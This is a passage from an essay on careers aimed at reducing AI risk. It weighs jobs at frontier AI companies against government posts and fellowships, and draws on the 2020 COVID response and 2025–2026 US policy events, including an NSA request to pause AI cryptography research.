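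It helps to settle some things before starting the job. Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval to publish about his own work there, but could otherwise write freely as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He said he would have a strong reason to leave if he couldn't do the public writing he wanted. Other people could list the events that would make them object or resign, and give the list to a friend outside the company who will ask about it.

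### The harm an insider can do

80,000 Hours thinks most jobs at frontier AI companies mainly help the company succeed and bring transformative AI sooner, which leaves less time to make it safe. These jobs include sales, recruitment and operations, as well as research on more powerful models.

Karnofsky replies that if everyone who shares his worries avoided AI companies, progress would probably slow only slightly, because the remaining companies do not want to slow down and would take over the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome slower progress, but thinks losing careful people would do more harm than the slowdown would do good. Even if he is right, this does not show that any particular job does good. Some people also argue that if they turned down a harmful job, somebody else would do it. 80,000 Hours finds this argument weak, because a company usually offers a job to the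 person it expects to do it best, and doing a harmful job better causes more harm.

There is a similar dispute about whole companies. Amodei admits that being ahead lets Anthropic push its rivals to adopt better practices but also speeds up the field. He adds that a company that isn't ahead can also set an example, though a less powerful one. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to race for the lead, especially as he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

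Employees known for worrying about AI risk can also make a company look safer than it is, because outsiders may assume that such people would not work somewhere reckless. Carlsmith tried to prevent this by publishing his doubts when he joined Anthropic. He wrote that the technology the company and its competitors are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. This helps people who read what he wrote, but many others will know only that he works at Anthropic.

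Money and loyalty may also change an insider's judgement. Carlsmith decided to accept shares in Anthropic for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and freedom. He plans to arrange his finances so that he can comfortably leave or see the shares lose their value. An Anthropic employee who replied to him thought their own judgement was affected very little by shares and more by colleagues' views and the wish to keep a good job. Others answered that people do not notice everything that sways them. Someone suggested that employees with shares can be more persuasive inside the company, because they too would lose money if it took the safer course.

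OpenAI's staff had a financial reason to want Altman back in 2023, because his removal had put a planned sale of employee shares at risk. Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic by leaving two months before he would have received any, though he still had shares in OpenAI. Refusing shares removes one source of bias, but a person can still be reluctant to disappoint friends or leave an exciting project.

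80,000 Hours thinks that some safety, security and governance jobs at frontier AI companies are among the best available for reducing risk, and that most other jobs there are best avoided. It last revised this advice substantially in 2024, after events had made it more worried about these companies. It treats influence over a company's culture or decisions as a possible bonus, not a main reason to join, and it wants people to be willing to leave if they conclude their work is harmful.

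It also rates these companies among the best places to gain skills and contacts for later work on AI. But governments and independent evaluators may distrust someone who has worked for a frontier AI company, especially if they still own shares in it.

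## Does a job in government give influence when it matters?

The case for starting early looks strongest in government, because much of what an official needs takes a long time to get. But officials have little control over whether their post will still exist or matter when crunch time comes.

In the United States, an employer has to sponsor a person's security clearance, and investigators may then spend months, sometimes more than a year, looking into the person's finances, travel and foreign contacts. Someone who leaves cleared work can usually get the clearance back fairly easily for about two years. An official who wants to change a rule also needs less formal advantages, such as knowing which office must approve the change, knowing who can block it, and having colleagues who will return a call. Karnofsky wrote in *Jobs that can help with the most important century* that jobs in government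 and the think tanks around it suit generalists but probably take a long time to have an impact.

80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023) makes one of the fuller arguments for these jobs. It argues that few people in the US government understood advanced AI, and that elected officials, who have to be generalists, rely on specialists to both shape and carry out their priorities. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees 80,000 Hours interviewed could describe having had a large positive impact, though it could not check their stories. Their examples more often involved stopping a harmful policy than starting a good one.

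80,000 Hours also roughly estimated that a federal employee in Washington will spend 6% of their career in the Senior Executive Service, the top layer of the civil service, and guessed that its readers would do better. But those years mostly come late in a career. If crunch time falls within the next few years, a new graduate who joins now will almost certainly still be junior. Junior officials often draft what senior ones sign, so they can influence a decision, but only if their office is handling it.

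### Fellowships and other ways in

Fellowships let people skip some of the usual wait for a policy job. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit, trains people who know about AI, biotechnology or other new technologies and pays them to work full-time in federal agencies, Congress or Washington think tanks. The funding lasts one to two years, with salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000, according to a listing at Rutgers University. Past hosts include the Departments of Commerce and State and the Senate Commerce Committee.

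Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, a job advertisement from early 2026, lists more than 80 full-time placements since 2022, while another Horizon advertisement, on Mediabistro, lists more than 100. Horizon's largest group, 27 people, began work in 2025, according to its annual review, as quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Over 90% of former fellows have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

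That is a good record of getting people into such jobs, though some of them would probably have found one anyway, since Horizon chooses strong candidates. The figure also does not measure how many later had a say in an important decision about AI.

RAND, a research organisation that has advised the US government since the 1940s, runs a Technology and Security Policy Fellowship. Its fellows mostly do research at RAND and brief officials from there, which suits people who want to learn the subject before looking for a government post. There seem to be no comparable public figures on what fellows do afterwards.

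### What happened in March 2020

People who expect to have most of their impact in a few short periods often point to March 2020, when governments had days to decide how to respond to COVID-19. The people who influenced those decisions had gained their influence in very different ways.

Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, had modelled epidemics for the UK government since 2001. On 16 March 2020 his team published a projection of about 250,000 Covid deaths in Britain even with measures milder than a lockdown, and the country locked down a week later. Ben Warner, a physicist and data scientist, had worked in Downing Street for only about three months. He sat in on the government's scientific advisers' meetings, and by 13 March he and a few others were telling the prime minister's chief adviser that the existing plan would overwhelm the hospitals.

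Carter Mecher, a doctor at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, had helped write American pandemic plans in the 2000s. Starting in January, he emailed a group of officials and scientists to warn them that the outbreak would be very bad, but the people who could order a response were slow to act. Warner had far less preparation than Mecher but probably had more effect on what his government did that month, because he worked a few doors from the prime minister.

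Kate Bingham had spent decades investing in new medicines, and had no government career or job in Downing Street, when the prime minister asked her in May 2020 to run the UK's Vaccine Taskforce. The taskforce secured doses of several vaccines before anyone knew which would work. Her appointment suggests that a government in trouble can give someone access within days if it wants their skills badly enough.

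The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the official public investigation, examined who gave advice. Scientists reached ministers mainly through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, whose participants the chief scientific and medical advisers chose. Many already sat on standing committees about epidemics, so long-standing relationships helped determine who gave advice. In its first report, in 2024, the Inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza, and that its experts had been prone to groupthink. In November 2025 it recommended recruiting the group's experts openly. Many well-prepared people were in place during the week by which lockdown was late, a delay that the Inquiry estimated led to about 23,000 deaths in England.

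The comparison with AI is only partly sound. Most experts on epidemics worked in universities and public bodies, whereas a few companies hold much of the knowledge about the most capable AI models, and officials depend on what those companies tell them. The pandemic also lasted long enough for Kate Bingham, appointed in May, to make a great difference. If the AI window lasts only a few months, there may be no time to appoint someone like her. People also remember cases like these and tend to forget the officials who prepared for years but were in posts where they had no influence.

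### Changes of government and dismissals

A new administration can undo years of positioning in weeks. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, including the reporting rules that Shulman had welcomed. The following month his administration dismissed thousands of federal employees still on probation, most of them recent hires. People who had just entered government to work on AI were especially exposed. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left that month, and in June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

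CAISI's leadership was even less stable in 2026. Collin Burns lasted less than a week as head. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*) and gave no public reason (24matins 2026, *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va*). Arvind Raman, who runs the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, then took over as acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Anyone who had spent years building a relationship with one of these directors would have had to start again.

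The British equivalent had a steadier 2025. It changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February, but kept its technical staff and its model-testing work. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also became the prime minister's adviser on AI that year. She was well prepared, having worked on AI governance at OpenAI and helped found a research centre on the subject, but she had been in government for only about two years. New institutions seem to promote people faster than old ones.

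Early in 2025, a federal employee with almost four years in AI policy asked 80,000 Hours whether to stay. The adviser replied in *Ask a career advisor* that staying could well be worthwhile, because few officials understood AI and the turmoil might leave even fewer. The adviser also pointed to openings at RAND, the Brookings Institution and the Secure AI Project for anyone who had to leave or could not bear to stay. This is reasonable advice for someone already in government, but it is a weaker reason to join, because a newcomer would face the same job insecurity without four years of knowledge to offer.

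### Who pays the fellows?

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding Horizon fellows in congressional offices and federal departments working on AI. Open Philanthropy had close ties to the AI industry. Its cofounder, Karnofsky, had served on OpenAI's board and was married to Anthropic's president. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention away from present harms, such as discrimination, and towards speculative catastrophes. Some also thought that rules aimed at catastrophe, such as licences for powerful models, would protect the leading companies from smaller rivals.

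Horizon's defenders reply that it has no policy agenda, that host offices choose their fellows, and that the fellows answer to those offices. They can also point out that scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress since 1973, and that without outside money many offices would have nobody who understood the technology.

These are good answers to the charge that a funder gives fellows instructions, but weaker answers to the worry about selection. A programme can shift an office's priorities just by choosing people who already share the funder's concerns. For someone positioning themselves, the practical problem is that a minister or senator may come to see them as another organisation's representative. Being open about the funding helps, and so does moving to a government salary.

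### Who was let in at the end of 2026?

In October, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, also lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

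All four named members of the task force are political appointees. Clayton is a lawyer who used to run the financial markets regulator, and his Senate confirmation hearing for the intelligence post was only in July. None of the four got there by spending years on AI safety in the civil service. Specialists may still shape the task force's work as staff, and Trump said it would consult AI companies, public interest groups and religious organisations. Even so, the president's confidence was more useful than knowledge of AI for getting a seat in October.

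Officials with technical skill and clearances mattered more in the second case. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that during 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, and to a lesser extent Google, told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast on the mathematics behind encryption. The NSA then reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

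The NSA was also considering requiring people in the AI industry to have a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, and wanted to see important findings first, according to unnamed sources in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026). The article, a Reuters story, also reports that all three companies had paused. Some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Sam Altman accepted that the government should decide "who sees what when".

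This strongly supports the claim that some kinds of access are hard to get in a crisis. If the rule takes effect, a cryptographer with a clearance could keep working while an equally good colleague waited for months or was excluded because of their nationality. But the clearance would be of little use without skill in cryptography. An AI policy generalist who had earned one would have no obvious place on a small team of mathematicians.

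VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, some of the most important decisions about AI in 2026 happened at an agency that career advice on AI risk seldom recommends first. But an NSA official who thought a classified decision was reckless could face prosecution for describing it in public, whereas Jacob Coxon could leave Anthropic and tell millions of people why.

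Even a place on the small team might give less control than it seems. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. One of the story's sources said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind.

### Influence from outside

Governments often take ideas from people they do not employ. RAND helped draft the reporting rules in Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, though the rules lasted less than fifteen months. Politico reported RAND's role and noted that it had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worked in the White House until 2022, so RAND's influence came partly from his earlier government job.

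Advocates had a more lasting success in California. Encode, which a teenager founded in 2020, and the Secure AI Project were two of the three organisations that sponsored SB 53, the state's transparency law. Their allies had lost the year before, when the governor vetoed a stricter bill and asked a group of academics for advice. The academics recommended transparency and whistleblower protections, and SB 53 contains both. The outsiders needed a legislator, Senator Scott Wiener, to carry the bill, but they did not need government jobs or clearances. A new president cannot revoke a state law, though Congress could override it.

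Outsiders have the least influence when a decision is secret. Newspapers reported the NSA's request in December, but Anthropic had been holding back its cryptography research since October, according to one of the sources in Geo News. An advocate who objected to the pause, or wanted it to cover more than cryptography, would have learned of it about two months after it began.
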